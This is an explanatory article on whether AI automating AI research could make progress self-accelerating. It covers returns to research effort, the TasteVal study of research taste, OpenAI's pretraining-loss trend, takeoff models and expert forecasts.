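If AI did all the research, doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Those researchers could find further improvements, but each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

The returns to research effort, r, measure which effect is stronger. When research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. In a fully automated lab, progress gradually slows if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and speeds up if r is above 1.

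Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, according to Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. But the calculation assumes that no other bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of compute.

The historical data can't easily support that assumption. Compute grew quickly while researchers were making the improvements, so an estimate that credits them to labour may be too high. Ho and Whitfill themselves call for experiments as the best way to improve the evidence, in a piece listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

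#### How much would AI have to help?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research effort.** They use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. This is similar to Ho and Whitfill's r, but "effort" here includes compute as well as labour.
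- **The gain in capability from better software.** Making software 2.7 times as efficient raises the ECI by about 6.5 points.
- **The gain in research effort from better AI.** This is the proportional increase in effort for each extra ECI point, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

Progress keeps accelerating if the product is above 1. With the first two values at 1 and 6.5, each extra ECI point has to add at least 15% to research effort.

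For a rough comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the model released with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. If AI had made researchers four times as productive by the time Opus 4.8 came out, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point would correspond to a gain of about 9%. With Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times, the gain would be about 6% per point. The gain for the whole research process would be smaller still, because research also needs compute.

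So AI progress doesn't seem to be sustaining its own acceleration yet, but this conclusion depends on r. If r were 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, and the staff's fourfold gain, which averages 9% per point over 16 points, would just exceed it. Each new point also probably adds more to research than earlier ones did, so the latest points may add more than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues accept that acceleration could become self-sustaining in the near future.

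### Is choosing experiments still a job for people?

Many people expected AI to write research code long before it could choose good experiments. If they were right, researchers' judgment, often called research taste, would limit progress even if coding took no time.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this ability on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. In each attempt, a person or an AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, always wrote and ran the code, so their own coding ability couldn't affect the result much.

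Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, with at least two experts per task. They compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task. If a model needed 10 hours of chip time to match a result that took the expert 20, it was twice as efficient.

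Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, while an expert's cost $9,123. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This is strong evidence against the claim that choosing experiments must remain a human bottleneck. An AI can now do it better than experts when someone supplies a clear problem and a quick way to measure success. But the gain in efficiency doesn't mean that all research is now 2.3 times as fast:

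- **People had already chosen the problems.** The test didn't measure whether a model could tell which problem was worth solving in the first place.
- **Success was easy to measure.** On four tasks, the researchers also tried hiding the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the lower figure is probably unfair to the model.
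- **The final results improved more slowly.** The models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.
- **The models didn't invent anything fundamentally new.** Of 540 submissions that the researchers classified, none contained a component missing from the existing literature.

Claude Fable 5.1's failure to meet the standard for invention doesn't show that people are better, because none of the experts' submissions met it either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to develop a major new idea. However, the best experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. They measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

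A large lab also runs many experiments at once, on far more chips. A model that needs half as many hours on one chip won't necessarily need half as many chips to finish in the same time. If AI's advantage does carry over to large labs, it partly relieves the compute bottleneck, because better choices let a lab learn more from the same compute, which faster coding alone can't do.

### Has AI research already sped up?

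The models that research produces are more direct evidence of how fast it is moving. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this measure and proposed that AI companies use it to set shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

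The faster fall may reflect a backlog of human research at OpenAI, so it doesn't mean that AI made research seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and trained larger models on compute it had accumulated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the start of the faster period as the product of two years of research.

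The published figures fit this explanation fairly well. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a later model that began producing major mathematical results. Over the roughly three and a half years between them, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, only twice as fast as in the slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2.

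Measuring AI's contribution means separating it from the effects of added compute and human research. Suppose the old methods would have needed 60 times the previous model's compute to match a new model's loss. If the company used 20 times as much compute, better methods account for the remaining factor of three. If people would have found a twofold improvement without AI, AI contributed a factor of 1.5. Outsiders can't do this calculation for OpenAI because they have only uncertain estimates of the compute used for recent models.

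AI research can also progress through better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training methods. Agents can quickly write filters for existing data, but they may speed up the collection of new data much less.

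Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that pretraining loss also leaves out the later stage in which models learn from attempting tasks. Broader measures show a less dramatic change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ECI doesn't show the same break as OpenAI's loss. METR suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use longer answers.

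Anthropic's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in late 2025. A recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) argues that reasoning training could also explain this. OpenAI's rate had roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to help much, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. These data don't establish how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI doing research.

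### From automated coding to automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a model of how automated coding could lead to much faster progress. Its first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. The model then works roughly as follows:

1. Better AI provides more coding labour.
2. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a lab can run.
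3. Research taste determines how much the lab learns from each experiment.
4. The lab uses what it learns to make better AI, which provides more coding labour and better taste.

A bottleneck like the one in software companies would appear at the second step. If agents write code for ten times as many experiments but the lab has compute for only twice as many, the rest wait, like pull requests waiting for a reviewer. Bad code also does harm at this step, because an experiment with a hidden bug uses up compute and may give a misleading answer.

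Because of the third step, the model can still predict very fast progress after coding speed stops mattering. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that getting from an Automated Coder to an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 1.5 years at full speed.

Jaffe and Sherburn tried replacing the model's assumption about taste with their own measurements. One of the model's creators, Daniel Kokotajlo, had assumed that taste doubles with about every 8 ECI points, but in TasteVal it doubled with every 4.6. The change had a large effect on the simulations:

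| Result | Kokotajlo's assumption | TasteVal's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligent AI before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligent AI | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that gains on one chip carry over to large labs, and that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments. The third assumption is especially doubtful, because TasteVal has no data on choosing problems.

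#### Why the last human tasks matter

Automating only part of AI research can produce a burst of progress that soon ends. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two parts of a training process that each use half the compute, training becomes at most twice as efficient until someone improves the other part.

A fully automated lab wouldn't have to wait for people to do that. In another calculation, based on Cunningham and colleagues' model, Jaffe and Sherburn find that if AI did all the research, acceleration would sustain itself for most plausible parameter values. If a third of research spending still went to people, acceleration would sustain itself only for the more optimistic half of those values, and for none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

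By that test, today's labs probably don't qualify. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute made up the rest and 90% of it went to experiments, then experiments made up about 60% of the cost, twice the limit. But these shares may be changing quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

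Sceptics can argue that the remaining human tasks are much harder to automate than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks AI can complete in real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Real research involves unclear goals and unfamiliar problems, so an AI that does well on TasteVal might still need people to decide what to work on and whether to trust the results. Long training runs would also limit the pace of research, even if an AI could do all of the researchers' work perfectly.

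Supporters of the faster forecasts can reply that AI keeps taking over tasks people thought would hold it back. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Better software could also make each experiment cheaper, and labs can improve an existing model with further training instead of waiting for a new one. Progress in AI research can directly ease some of the limits on further progress, whereas faster coding at a software company doesn't create more customers.

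That difference makes a lasting limit less likely in AI research than in ordinary software development. But labs still have to reach the point where AI does nearly all the work, and rapid progress on tasks with clear scores may not be enough. Faster research could also improve AI mainly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and much less at other tasks.

### What do experts expect?

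In a METR study published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

These forecasts predate most of the progress described here, so the same people might give higher numbers now. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Pachocki wrote in November that a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

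Clark and Pachocki can see unpublished results, but their companies benefit if investors expect rapid progress. Their predictions also concern different events from the METR forecast. An AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress, especially if the work had to wait for chips.
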